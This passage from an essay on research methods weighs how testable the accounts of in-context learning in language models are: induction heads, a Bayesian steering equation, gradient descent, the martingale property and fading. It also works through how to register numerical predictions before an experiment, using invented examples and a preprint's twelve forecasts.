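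In the experiment, one-layer models did develop in-context learning. The team report that it also formed earlier in "two-layer and larger models", but elsewhere they state that they present smeared-key models only at one and two layers, so the evidence on timing beyond one layer comes from two-layer models. The rival explanation is most plausible in large models, which have many more heads, and the experiment can't rule it out there. Olsson and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions about large models from the experiment, and add that the mechanism could also change later in training.

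In one-layer models, the jump shows that giving keys information about the previous token is enough to produce much more in-context learning. Even there, it is weaker evidence that induction heads in particular are responsible, because smeared keys let any head match on pairs of neighbouring tokens, which might improve predictions in ways other than induction.

The hypothesis, experiment and result all appeared together in March 2022, so the prediction has no date of its own. The team may have tried other changes to the architecture first and reported the one that worked. A dated note could have ruled this out if it had described the change and set a threshold, such as a rise of at least 0.3 nats in a one-layer model. Worrall's view suggests that the missing date matters less here, because the only new parameter was learned in training and the team had little to adjust after seeing the curves.

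Olsson and colleagues grade their evidence for two claims, that induction heads produce some in-context learning and that they produce most of it. For small attention-only models, they rate the evidence for both claims as strong and causal. For small models that also contain MLPs, the blocks in most transformers that process each position separately, the evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning drops to medium. For large models it is medium and only correlational, and the team rate the smeared-key experiment as weak evidence there. The grades depend on whether the evidence is causal and how far it extends, not on when anyone made a prediction. The argument from timing would still be correlational even if a team had registered it a year in advance.

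### A Bayesian equation for examples and steering

Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" Each set belonged to a persona, such as a psychopath, a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each prompt contained up to 128 statements with the persona's yes-or-no answers, followed by a new statement. The team measured the probability that the model would answer the new statement as the persona would. They also steered the model towards or away from the persona at various strengths.

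Their account treats the model as weighing two concepts, the persona and everything else. The log odds of the persona are:

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of examples and m is the steering strength. The constant b is the log odds with no examples and no steering, and a is the amount each unit of steering adds. γ sets the size of the examples' effect, and α sets how quickly the contribution of each additional example shrinks. The model switches to the persona where the log odds reach zero, a probability of 50%.

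In simple Bayesian inference, equally strong examples would each add the same amount to the log odds, so α would be 0. Earlier studies had found that language models learn more slowly than this as examples accumulate, following a power law. The team added α to account for those findings, so this part of the equation comes from known results and not from the Bayesian idea.

An invented case shows how much depends on α. Suppose there is no steering, b is −6 and γ is 1.5, so that the log odds are −6 + 1.5N^(1−α). The probability of the persona's answer is then:

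| Examples | α = 0.5 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 5% | 7% |
| 10 | 22% | 49% |
| 16 | 50% | 87% |
| 32 | 92% | over 99% |

The switch comes at 16 examples if α is 0.5 and at about 10 if it is 0.4. This agrees with Bigelow and colleagues' own formula for the switching point:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

With these numbers, the bracket is 6/1.5 = 4. Squaring it gives 16, and raising it to the power 1/0.6 gives about 10. Steering changes the starting point. If a is 2 and α is 0.5, a steering strength of 1 moves the switch from 16 examples to about 7, and a strength of −1 delays it to about 28.

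The first of the paper's three predictions is that the probability will follow an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate. Anil and colleagues had already reported a steep rise of this type in 2024, using three of the paper's five question sets. Bigelow and colleagues began by replicating that rise, and in their abstract they describe the S-shape as something their model explains. The S-shape is a fitted result, although one heading calls it a prediction.

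The second is that the curve will also be S-shaped in steering strength. The team derived this by assuming that models represent concepts as directions in their activations. But to check it, they compare the data with curves fitted to all of the data, so this is a fitted result too.

The third prediction is that the effects of examples and steering will add up in the log odds, and that the equation will give the switching point for each steering strength. The team present additivity as a new finding. They did hold data back for this prediction, and the predicted switching points correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones for Llama-3.1-8B, the main model. This is both a held-out test and an undated prediction.

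### What the correlation of 0.98 can show

The main result of Bigelow and colleagues is a correlation of 0.98 between the equation's predictions and the model's behaviour on held-out data, averaged over the five personas. They ran 25 different numbers of examples at each of 29 steering strengths, which gives 725 values per persona, each an average over 100 sampled prompts. For ten-fold cross-validation, they divided the strengths into ten groups, nine with three neighbouring strengths and one with two. They predicted the values in each group after fitting the four constants to the other nine groups.

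It is a real held-out test, but an easy one to pass. Most of the strengths are only 0.1 apart. Suppose the group left out contains strengths 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and that with eight examples the model gives the persona's answer 31% of the time at strength 0.1 and 50% at 0.5. A straight line between those two points, which requires no Bayesian theory, predicts about 40% at 0.3, and so does an equation whose log odds change evenly between them. This is interpolation, because the held-out values lie between values used in the fit. Only the groups at the two ends of the range test extrapolation, and the average of 0.98 combines them with the rest.

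Leaving out a tenth of the data also changes the fit very little. Four constants have little room to overfit 725 values, so the correlation would probably have been about as high without cross-validation. Fitting the data with so few constants is still some evidence for the equation, which would have fitted badly if steering had mattered less and less as examples accumulated, or if the two had combined in some other way. The result is good evidence that the effects roughly add up over this range, but much weaker evidence that the model is doing Bayesian inference, since other equations with S-shaped curves could fit similar data. Comparing the equation with ordinary logistic regression on steering strength and the logarithm of the number of examples would help show what the Bayesian derivation adds.

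A correlation can also be high because the data are easy to fit. The models adopted these personas after relatively few examples, so many of the values are close to 100%. An equation that only got the low and high regions right would already correlate well with the data. The correlation for the switching points is more informative, and it fell to 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the two other models.

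The choice of data also made success more likely. Bigelow and colleagues chose these personas because models learn them quickly enough to show the whole curve, including the final plateau, within 128 examples. This is a sensible way to study the curve, but it made the S-shape a condition for including a persona. A persona that a model picked up gradually over thousands of examples, or never fully adopted, would have been left out.

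They made similar choices about steering. They tried every second layer of each model and used the one where steering worked best. They then tested 33 strengths between −10 and 10 but fitted the equation to only 29, the number they tested between −3 and 3. With very strong steering, the model's answers drifted towards chance and the equation no longer held. The team report this and suggest that strong steering pushes activations outside the region where the assumption of linear directions applies. But they used the data to find the range where the equation holds. That range differs between personas, and the equation can't predict it.

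In some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that these models might represent beliefs nonlinearly, that their own method of building the steering vector might be at fault, or that the models might not represent the concept. Any of these could be true, but if all three can be used to explain a failure, it is hard to say what result would have counted against the account.

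The equation did reasonably well beyond the original data. The team fitted it to two other models of similar size, and the revision of March 2026 applies it to a Llama model with 70 billion weights and to a sentiment task with switched labels. The revision also covers concepts that models favour from the start, where the correlation was lower, at 0.87. The team first published the equation in 2025, so its form may predate some of these experiments. But the results are still not dated predictions, because the team fitted the constants to each new set of data and the earlier version did not set a level of agreement below which the account would fail.

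Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) have since looked inside a model for the changing belief that the equation describes. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, they gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 statements by one of three personas. They had used other statements to build a direction for each persona, and they described the model's activations as a mixture of these three directions. The right persona's share of the mixture rose from a third to 0.95 as the number of statements grew. This result fits the Bayesian account, but it also fits any account in which a longer prompt gradually moves the activations towards one persona.

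Yan and colleagues ran a more exact test on small transformers that they trained on artificial data, such as rolls of biased dice. Because they knew how they had generated each sequence, they could calculate the exact probability that a Bayesian observer would give to each source. The mixture in the model's activations closely tracked those probabilities. Nobody can calculate the corresponding probabilities for a persona in a real language model, and the team describe that part of their evidence as "qualitative rather than formal". In the language model, they took activations from layer 6, whereas Bigelow and colleagues found that steering the same model worked best at layer 12, so the two groups may not have studied the same representation.

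### A harder test of the same equation

A stronger test would forecast the switching point for a persona left out of the fit. Researchers could measure b directly by asking the new persona's questions with no examples and no steering. In the invented case, the model would give the persona's answer about 0.25% of the time, or log odds of −6. The researchers would then calculate the switching point from this b and the γ and α already fitted on the other five personas, and record it before running the prompts with examples.

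The less the constants vary between personas, the riskier this forecast is. If γ is always close to 1.5 and α lies between 0.4 and 0.5 for all five personas, the forecast is a switch between 10 and 16 examples, and a switch at 40 would count clearly against the equation. If α instead ranges from 0.3 to 0.6, the forecast stretches from about 7 examples to 32, and the new persona's switch would almost certainly fall within that range. In that case, the equation would describe each curve well once someone had measured it, but would do little to predict when a model will switch.

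The same procedure would work for a new model. Researchers would measure b on that model, keep γ and α from the old ones, and forecast the switch for each persona. This is a harder test because it assumes that different models learn from examples at the same rate. If the forecast failed but the equation still fitted with newly estimated constants, the additive form could still be correct, but the claim that the equation predicts switching points in new models would be wrong.

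An alternative that takes less work is to fit the constants on prompts with only a few examples and forecast the rest of the curve. In the invented case, the curves for α = 0.5 and α = 0.4 differ by less than 3 percentage points at four examples but by 37 points at sixteen, so a small error in the early measurements would produce a large error in the forecast. The researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a forecast error would lead them to reject the account.

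## Choosing a prediction that could fail

Nearly every account of in-context learning implies that performance will fall if researchers damage the right part of the model. This prediction usually comes true, but it rarely helps anyone choose between accounts. The drop in label copying after the ablation of head 3, for example, doesn't help. The Bayesian account doesn't specify which heads matter, so it is compatible with any pattern of damage.

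A prediction is more useful if one account requires it and a rival rules it out. To find one, researchers can look for an assumption that the two accounts don't share and build a prompt on which it changes the answer. In the earlier regression problem, the examples pair 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and one step of gradient descent predicts 6 for an input of 3. If the model was trained only on lines with slopes of 1 and 2, a Bayesian model that considers only those slopes also predicts about 6, so this prompt can't separate the accounts. Doubling the outputs, so that the examples pair 1 with 4 and 2 with 8, does separate them. The gradient step then gives a weight of 0.2 × (4×1 + 8×2) = 4 and a prediction of 12. The Bayesian model is still limited to slopes of 1 and 2, and 2 fits the examples better, so it predicts about 6.

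This prompt would not distinguish gradient descent from a Bayesian model that allows any slope, because both would predict about 12. A test therefore applies to a particular version of an account, and researchers have to specify which one.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, build such prompts systematically. Their sequences pair 16 input positions with labels of 0 or 1. Under a threshold rule, the label changes from 0 to 1 at some position and stays 1 at all higher positions. Under an interval rule, it can change back to 0 at a higher position. They construct pairs of histories that are equally probable under every threshold rule but give different evidence for an interval. A model must therefore make the same predictions after both histories if it considers only thresholds, and different ones if it also considers intervals.

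The four accounts differ on outcomes such as these:

| Account | Outcome it requires | Rival that expects otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce most few-shot learning | Disabling them lowers few-shot accuracy more than disabling as many function-vector heads | Function vectors |
| Function vectors carry the task | A vector taken from prompts with examples works on prompts without any | Induction heads, which would have no examples to copy from |
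| Gradient descent on all examples at once, starting from zero | Doubling every output in a regression prompt doubles the prediction | Bayesian inference over a fixed set of tasks |
| Bayesian inference that treats order as irrelevant | Reordering the examples changes nothing | Gradient descent on one example at a time |

Yin and Steinhardt's ablations and Todd and colleagues' steering experiments already favour function vectors on the first two rows, at least for few-shot accuracy. The other two rows concern accounts that researchers have tested mainly by varying the order of examples.

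### Do language models learn by gradient descent?

For linear regression, von Oswald and colleagues showed how to choose an attention layer's weights so that it takes a gradient step. Each token holds an example's input xᵢ and output yᵢ, and the layer starts from a linear model W. The keys and queries keep only the inputs, so the match between an example and the query is the product of their inputs. The values hold the linear model's error on each example. The layer multiplies each error by the match, adds up the results and scales the sum:

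change at the query = (η/N) · Σ (W xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ · x)

Here x is the query's input, N is the number of examples and η is the step size. Reversing the sign gives the change that one step of gradient descent would make to the prediction for x. With W = 0 and η/N = 0.2, this gives the earlier prediction of 6.

The construction proves that suitable weights exist but leaves open whether training finds them. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) studies this question for models trained on random regression problems. According to a summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), each layer beyond the first can take a further step of "preconditioned" gradient descent, which scales the step differently in different directions. For regression models, this suggests a precise forecast that the prediction after the fourth layer should match the result of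 four gradient steps.

Language models, however, are trained on ordinary text. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argued that results from models built to solve regression problems are little evidence of how language models work. They first compared the constructed weights with those of LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-weight model from Meta. For a model of that width, over 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, while the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is a poor test, because the account doesn't require those particular matrices. Rotating the coordinates in which a model stores its activations would fill the matrices with non-zero entries without changing the computation. It is harder to answer their objection that the construction sets the scale η/N for one number of examples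 and doesn't explain how the same weights would handle a prompt with a different number.

Their main argument is that gradient descent on all the examples at once averages their gradients, so the order of the examples can't affect the result. Other researchers had already found that order affects language models' answers, so this consequence of the account was already known to be false when Shen and colleagues drew it. To measure the size of the effect, they gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from AGNews, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, in ten different orders, and recorded how much the probabilities of the possible next tokens varied. They also fine-tuned the model on the same examples, changing its weights with ordinary gradient descent and with two variants, SGD and Adam, that can update on a few examples at a time. In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than fine-tuning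 with any of the three methods. Results were similar for GPT-J and Qwen-7B.

Sensitivity to the order of examples rules out an exact match with gradient descent on all the examples at once. It is weaker evidence against versions that take one example at a time, as a construction by Akyürek and colleagues does, because their results can also depend on order. Suppose the input 1 is paired with the output 2 in one example and 4 in another. If the weight starts at 0 and each step corrects half of the error, taking the 2 first gives a final weight of 2.5, and taking the 4 first gives 2. Shen and colleagues trained for 200 passes over the examples, measured order sensitivity every 20 passes, and found that it shrank as training went on. A model reads its prompt once, so a single pass would have been a fairer comparison.

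Shen and colleagues also compared the models' answers directly, using one, two, four or eight examples from each of four classification datasets. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, following earlier suggestions about where an internal linear model might be. The ten most probable tokens overlapped less between the prompted and fine-tuned models than between two orderings of the same prompt. In-context learning was also usually more accurate than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with 512 examples instead of 8 raised accuracy from 42% to 69% on AGNews and from 49% to 75% on the sentiment dataset SST-2. They describe the higher accuracies as comparable to in-context learning with far fewer examples. With a single example, some version of fine-tuning nearly matched in-context learning on every dataset, but the version that did so differed across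 datasets.

Defenders of the account can reply that the team searched the wrong weights. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every subset of weights for an internal model, and that the universal equivalence they tested may be too strong a claim. Von Oswald and colleagues had expected to explain only part of the process. This reply is fair, but it leaves defenders without a forecast for a pretrained model. To make one, they would have to say which layers hold the internal model, or at least name a behaviour they expect, such as the model's predictions doubling when the outputs in a numerical prompt double.

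The account has also changed in response to results from larger models. As Shen and colleagues recount, Akyürek and colleagues found gradient descent only in small regression models and something closer to the Bayes-optimal solution in bigger ones. Von Oswald and colleagues kept gradient descent as the explanation for the bigger models by adding transformations of the data. Those models may work this way. But if the account can add a transformation whenever a model does better than plain gradient descent, it is hard to refute unless each addition leads to a new prediction.

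More recently, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in small regression models. In *When Context Sticks*, they trained transformers on linear and quadratic functions, then switched from one to the other partway through a prompt. Quadratic predictions after the switch were worse when more linear examples came before it. Gradient descent on the pooled examples would produce the same effect, and so would a Bayesian model that assumes one function per prompt, so the result doesn't favour either. It is also hard to tell what the team expected. They predict in their hypothesis section that training on the two functions in random order will give the weakest recovery, but they call that result surprising in their abstract, so the prediction is best treated as undated.

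### Do language models update like Bayesians?

If the examples in a prompt are independent draws from one source, their order carries no information, and a Bayesian model that knows this will ignore it. Statisticians call such data *exchangeable*. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence called the *martingale property*. Suppose a model generates some further data from its own predictions and then reads them. The invented data contain no new information about the source, so the model's prediction should stay the same on average. In symbols, for any number of steps k ahead:

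p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

Each Z is an observation. After n observations, the model must give a value z the same probability in the next position as in any later one.

For example, if a coin has come up heads in 7 of 10 flips, a Bayesian who started with every bias equally probable gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. If she imagines that flip as heads, her probability of heads on the one after rises to 9/13, and if she imagines tails, it falls to 8/13. She imagines heads 2/3 of the time, so the weighted average is still 2/3. A model might also start at 2/3 but be too likely to repeat its last outcome, giving heads 75% after an imagined head and 60% after an imagined tail. Its weighted average is 70%, so it has become more confident of heads without observing any new flips.

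Falck and colleagues explain the practical risk with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a language model to fill in the rest, to help decide whether to stop the trial early. If the martingale property fails, the model's prediction for a patient can depend on which other patients' results it filled in first.

They tested models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in three experiments on synthetic data whose source they knew. The property held over short sequences generated by the models, but over longer ones the predictions drifted in some settings. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian inference requires. They concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

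The martingale property was a good choice of prediction because it provably follows from the account, and a model that tends to repeat itself would violate it. But the test combines Bayes' rule with the assumption that the model treats its data as exchangeable, meaning that order doesn't matter. Order does matter in ordinary text, so a Bayesian model trained on text might reasonably allow for a source that changes partway through, and its predictions could then drift without breaking Bayes' rule. The observed drift still counts against accounts that assume independent examples, including, as Falck and colleagues point out, that of Xie and colleagues. Anyone who prefers a Bayesian model that is sensitive to order has to specify which effects of order it should show.

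Testing whether the order of the examples matters also can't distinguish the Bayesian account from the gradient-descent account, because order has no effect in either exchangeable Bayesian inference or gradient descent on all the examples at once.

Some later work assumes that models are roughly Bayesian and corrects for the ways they aren't. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) treats Bayesian behaviour as only approximate when models generate long sequences. It makes the generation less dependent on order and filters out data that violate the Bayesian assumption. This may give better estimates of uncertainty, but results after filtering can't show that the model was Bayesian to begin with.

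### Bayesian on average

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, concede that language models don't follow exact Bayesian inference on every ordering of the same examples. They argue that what matters is how much worse a model predicts than a Bayesian would, which they measure in extra bits of loss per prediction. If b is the Bayesian prediction, they show that:

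average gap between b and one ordering = gap between b and the averaged prediction + cost of using one ordering

The last term is never negative, so the average of a model's predictions over orderings is at least as close to the Bayesian answer as the prediction from a single ordering is on average.

This theorem about averages holds for any model, however bad. Suppose the Bayesian probability is 50%, and a model gives 70% with the examples in one order and 30% in the other. The model is wrong both times, with an error of about 0.13 bits each time, but its average is exactly right. If "Bayesian on average" meant only this, it would protect the Bayesian account from the evidence on example order without predicting anything.

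Chlon and colleagues claim that the gap between a model's predictions and those of a Bayesian predictor is small, which could have turned out to be false. They gave random sequences of symbols to two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion weights. Before comparing the predictions, they mixed each one with 1% of a uniform guess to avoid probabilities near zero. After 256 symbols, the gap was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger when there were two possible symbols, and 0.039 and 0.022 when there were four.

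A small gap after 256 symbols is weak evidence for Bayesian inference in particular, because most sensible methods agree by then. If 180 of the symbols are 1s, their plain frequency is 70.3% and the Bayesian probability is 70.2%. The predictions could also still depend substantially on the order of the symbols. By the team's own bound, with an average gap of 0.02 bits, the probabilities for two random orderings could typically differ by as much as 17 percentage points.

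Short sequences separate the methods better. After one symbol out of four possible ones, plain frequency gives the other three zero probability. The Qwen predictions, averaged over orderings, gave unseen symbols up to 68% of the probability and stayed within 0.2 bits of the Bayesian predictions. This is clear evidence against plain frequency, but that rival is easy to beat. The team's other "frequentist" rival adds one to every count before computing frequencies, which gives the same predictions as a Bayesian with a uniform prior. Beating it would favour one prior over another, but wouldn't show that the model is Bayesian.

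Their regression task is a better test. In the version with two input variables, they compared the 7-billion-weight model's expected answers with a full Bayesian solution and with deliberately misspecified ones. After 25 examples, the best misspecified solution matched the model slightly better than the full solution did (a correlation of 0.891 against 0.880). After 100 examples, the full solution matched much better (0.965 against 0.881). The reply therefore adds testable content, though most of it comes from these comparisons and very little from the averaging. A harder test would be to fix the prior beforehand and predict the gap on a single random ordering of 5 or 10 examples, in a model from another developer.

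Such a test would still cover only predictions. Li and colleagues also tested decisions by offering pretrained models of 7 and 8 billion weights the chance to pay for a predictor that could use interval rules. The models' predictions shifted as evidence of an interval built up. But when the models had only the history of observations, their decisions didn't change, even where a Bayesian would have paid. A Bayesian account that covers decisions as well as predictions would therefore have failed on these models.

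### Why in-context learning fades

In 2023, Singh, Chan and colleagues reported that in-context learning can appear during training and later fade. Their models had to classify items using labels given in the prompt. At first the models used induction heads to copy the right label, but after much longer training they lost this ability and relied on what they had memorised. Chan and colleagues had seen signs of the same effect a year earlier.

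*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reviews several later explanations and adds another. Fading alone is no reason to prefer any of them, because the researchers who proposed them all knew about it already. The choice between them depends on whether each also predicted something new.

One group of explanations attributes fading to competition between circuits, in which the parts of the model that copy from the prompt lose out to parts that memorise. Nguyen and Reddy observed such a competition and derived a theory of how it leads to fading. If fading depends on induction heads, it shouldn't happen in models that never form them. Wurgaft and colleagues found it in one-layer transformers without induction heads, which counts against the induction-head version of the explanation. Competition between other circuits could still be the cause.

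Carroll and colleagues explain fading in regression models as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Training favours a simple solution at first, then a more complex one once its greater accuracy outweighs its added complexity. This explains why the simple solution comes first, but not when the change happens. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, the analysis is only qualitative because its measure of complexity can't be estimated directly for the solutions being compared.

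Wurgaft and colleagues quantify the same trade-off. In one of their three tasks, each training sequence is a series of balls drawn from one of D urns, which hold different mixtures of colours. A model can predict the next ball in two ways. The *memorising predictor* works out which of the D urns the balls probably came from. The *generalising predictor* allows for any mixture and estimates it by adding one to the count of each colour, the rule that Chlon and colleagues class as frequentist. Memorising is more accurate on the training urns but more complex, because it requires a record of every urn.

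The team treat a trained model as a weighted mixture of the two predictors. The weight on memorising depends on the log odds:

log odds of memorising = γN^(1−α) · ΔL − C

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the amount by which memorising lowers the loss. C is the penalty for its extra complexity, which the team estimate by compressing each predictor's code and data and raising the result to a power β. Early in training the penalty dominates and the model generalises. The first term grows with training, in the same way as the contribution of examples in Bigelow and colleagues' equation, and memorising takes over when the log odds reach zero:

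N* = [C/(γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling C/ΔL would make fading take four times as long.

The team fitted α, β and γ to 80% of the combinations of training length and number of tasks, and held out the other 20% for testing. Across 72 sets of conditions, the equation accounted for about 97% of the variance in the regression models' predictions. But the team refitted the constants for each set, and held-out combinations that lie between fitted ones from the same training runs mostly test interpolation.

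They also list several "novel predictions", some of which could fail much more easily than others. One is that a model will move towards memorising along an S-shaped curve. They checked this by fitting a separate S-shaped curve, with three more constants, to each training run. Another is that behaviour will change rapidly near the crossover. They checked this by calculating how sharply the fitted curves bend. An S-shaped curve always bends most around its middle, so this check could hardly have failed once the curves fitted.

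The forecast of fading time was riskier. The equation implies that fading will take disproportionately longer as the number of urns grows, so the team trained models on 256 urns for 2 million steps and on 512 urns for 10 million. Fading did take disproportionately longer, but the last two measured times missed the forecast, as the models memorised more slowly than expected. The team had lowered the learning rate gradually in this experiment because they found that this kept models closer to the theory, and they suggest that the benefit wears off over long training. That could explain the misses, but it is a new hypothesis that needs its own test.

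Raventós and colleagues had argued that with enough different tasks, further training only brings a model closer to generalising. The equation instead implies a slow drift towards memorising even then, and Wurgaft and colleagues report such a drift. The prediction is undated, but it distinguishes between the two published views much better than the shape of a curve does.

A run with no fade wouldn't necessarily refute the theory. With very many urns, the two predictors give almost the same answers, so ΔL approaches zero and N* approaches infinity. Researchers can guard against this by calculating N* before a run and training well past that point.

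### Limiting a theory to the region where it fits

The theory makes a false prediction about the start of training. When N is zero, only the complexity penalty remains, so the equation implies that an untrained model generalises almost perfectly. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply the theory only after a point they call the *two-hypotheses threshold*.

To find it, they mix the two predictors in the proportion inferred from the model's outputs, and measure how far the model's predictions are from this mixture. The mismatch starts high and falls quickly. They set the threshold at 20% of the way up from the smallest mismatch to the largest for the urn and classification tasks, and at 10% for regression, where they found a stricter limit necessary. They describe the choice as heuristic. If the mismatch ranged from 0.1 to 1.1, for example, the theory would apply below 0.3 in the first two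 tasks and below 0.2 in the third.

The theory claims that a trained model behaves like a mixture of the two predictors and that the equation gives the proportions. The threshold protects the first claim by leaving out the part of training where it fails. Because the threshold is relative to the smallest mismatch, some part of training will always qualify, even if the model never closely resembles a mixture. The second claim could still fail, because a model could behave exactly like a mixture but in different proportions from those the equation gives at every step. The team report correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 between the calculated proportions and those measured from the models, which is much better evidence for the theory than how closely the models resemble a mixture within the chosen region. The abstract's statement that the framework predicts behaviour "throughout training" is too broad.

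Setting a limit from data is often legitimate. A spring stretches in proportion to its load only up to a point, which engineers find by overloading a few springs. They can then apply that limit to other springs made the same way, and if one stops stretching in proportion below the limit, they know something is wrong. If they instead set each spring's limit after testing that spring, no result could count against the rule. Bigelow and colleagues' range of steering strengths raises the same concern, because they found it from the data it was meant to describe.

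It also helps if researchers can apply the condition without seeing the outcome. Chlon and colleagues average over orderings only when order carries no information about the task, which anyone can decide by reading the prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues have a good reason for excluding early training, but they locate its end using the same outputs that the theory is meant to predict. They could instead find the threshold in runs with few tasks and apply it unchanged to runs with more, or start from the first step at which a model does better than always guessing the average. Repeating the analysis with limits of 5% and 40% would show how much the results depend on the choice of limit.

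The team might even be able to do without the threshold. They note that a predictor that always gives the average can describe a regression model early in training. Adding this predictor to the mixture would require more constants, but it would let the theory cover the first steps too and create a new prediction about when models stop guessing the average.

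## Writing and registering predictions before the experiment

Even a prediction that distinguishes two accounts is hard to refute if the researchers settle its details after seeing the results. Suppose a team expects function vectors to work for tasks about word meanings but not for tasks that change a word's letters, and then finds that adding a vector raises a model's accuracy at capitalising words from 10% to 30%. The team could count this as success or failure. It could also try other layers, prompts or scoring methods until the result matched its expectation.

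To rule this out, the team has to fix nine things in writing before it collects any data. An invented registration of the same prediction might look like this:

| What to fix | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, at a named revision of the public weights, run at 32-bit precision |
| Prompts | Two templates, written out in full, that don't name the task; 50 words for choosing settings and 200 others for the test |
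| Component-selection rule | One vector per task: the average activation at the last token over prompts with five correct examples, minus the average over the same words without examples |
| Metric | The share of test words for which the model's whole answer is exactly right, minus the same share without the vector |
| Layer and strength search | Every second layer at eight strengths; keep the pair that does best on the 50 words |
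| Direction and size of effect | A gain of at least 30 points for antonyms and at most 10 points for capitalisation |
| Pass threshold | The prediction holds if both are true, fails if capitalisation gains 20 points or more, and is otherwise undecided |
| Exclusions | Drop no words; call a task unscoreable if the model gets less than half of it right with ten examples |
| Conclusion from each outcome | If capitalisation gains 20 points, give up the claim about letters; if antonyms gain less than 30, blame the vectors and conclude nothing about letters |

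Some of these entries fix seemingly minor choices that can change a result completely. When Nadaf steered the base Llama model to capitalise words, accuracy was 0% with the template "[word] in uppercase is" and 90% with "The uppercase version of [word] is". The base model averaged 41% over eight templates, and the version trained to follow instructions averaged 73%. A team that could choose the template or the version after seeing the results could support almost any claim about how well steering works on this task.

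The metric matters just as much. For most answers, Nadaf scored the model as correct if the expected text appeared anywhere in its next few tokens. When the task is to give a word's first letter, a three-token continuation can easily contain that letter by accident. Nadaf also found that the vector for this task promotes single letters, but not the correct ones. So the vector may have raised the score partly by making the model produce more letters.

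The registration should state the numerical precision of the computation, because rounding error can be larger than a small difference between activations. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, a study of merged models, Zhu (2026) found that rounding error made up 75 to 90% of one such difference when computed at the usual 16 bits.

The thresholds have to allow for sampling error. When accuracy is near 50%, its standard error is about 3.5 points with 200 test words and about 7 points with 50. A team that tested only 50 words could miss a 10-point limit by chance alone.

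### Twelve forecasts and how they turned out

Nadaf's April 2026 preprint shows how numerical forecasts of this kind can turn out. He steered six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model each from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Half of his 12 forecasts are below, with his average accuracies when he added no vector:

| Task | Predicted | Observed mean | Lowest and highest model | Mean without a vector | Nadaf's label |
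|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.45–0.60 | 0.81 | 0.74, 0.88 | 0.38 | Falsified |
| Capital of a country | 0.40–0.65 | 0.67 | 0.24, 0.98 | 0.22 | Partially confirmed |
| English to Spanish | 0.25–0.50 | 0.86 | 0.80, 0.91 | 0.60 | Falsified |
| Plural | 0.30–0.50 | 0.96 | 0.85, 1.00 | 0.62 | Falsified |
| Capitalise | 0.00–0.05 | 0.47 | 0.03, 0.87 | 0.13 | Falsified |
| Reverse the sentiment | 0.00–0.05 | 0.11 | 0.05, 0.20 | 0.03 | Partially confirmed |

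All 12 observed means lie above the predicted ranges, including the six that Nadaf labels "partially confirmed". Those six are above their ranges by at most 0.06, and the other six by at least 0.21. For sentiment, the observed mean is more than twice the top of the range. A mean outside the range is a miss, however close, unless the author defined partial success beforehand.

The models also differed in ways the means don't show. The mean for capital cities is just above the predicted range, but none of the six models falls within that range, since four scored above it and two below. Nadaf doesn't specify whether the ranges apply to each model or to the average. If they apply to each model, 12 of the 72 results are within range, 56 are above and 4 are below.

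Testing the models without a vector first would have shown that some of the forecasts were implausible. All six models translated between 56% and 64% of the English words correctly before Nadaf added a vector, because his prompts named the task. A forecast of 25 to 50% with steering therefore implied that the vector would make them worse. It's better to predict the gain over the unsteered model. This can change how the tasks rank. On the base Llama model, capitalisation gained 34 points and antonyms gained 28, although antonyms had much higher final accuracy.

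An important strength of Nadaf's ranges is that they were narrow enough to fail. A forecast of 0.10 to 0.95 for every task would have contained 11 of the 12 means without indicating which tasks are hard. It therefore helps to consider the width of a range before counting successes, for example by checking how often a simple forecast, such as the same range for every task, would have done as well.

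### Reporting the best of many settings

Nadaf built each vector at 16 or more layers and tried it at eight strengths, for at least 128 settings per template. He then searched further around the best strength. For each template, he reports the highest accuracy he found on 50 test prompts, and he used no separate prompts to choose the setting.

Taking the best of 128 settings pushes results upwards. Suppose a vector does nothing and the model averages one right answer out of 50 (2%) at every setting. If the settings were independent, the best one would typically get four right, or 8%. The real settings are not independent, so the inflation is probably smaller. It could still matter for the tasks that Nadaf expected to stay below 5%, but it can't explain why plurals reached 96% instead of 50%.

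The search also makes the forecasts ambiguous. A forecast for a typical layer and strength will be lower than one for the best of 128 settings, and Nadaf doesn't say in his list which he meant. If he meant a typical setting, reporting the best one would push accuracy above the predicted range on every task, which is the pattern he found. The registration above avoids both problems by choosing the setting on 50 words and measuring accuracy on 200 others.

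### Predictions made after a pilot

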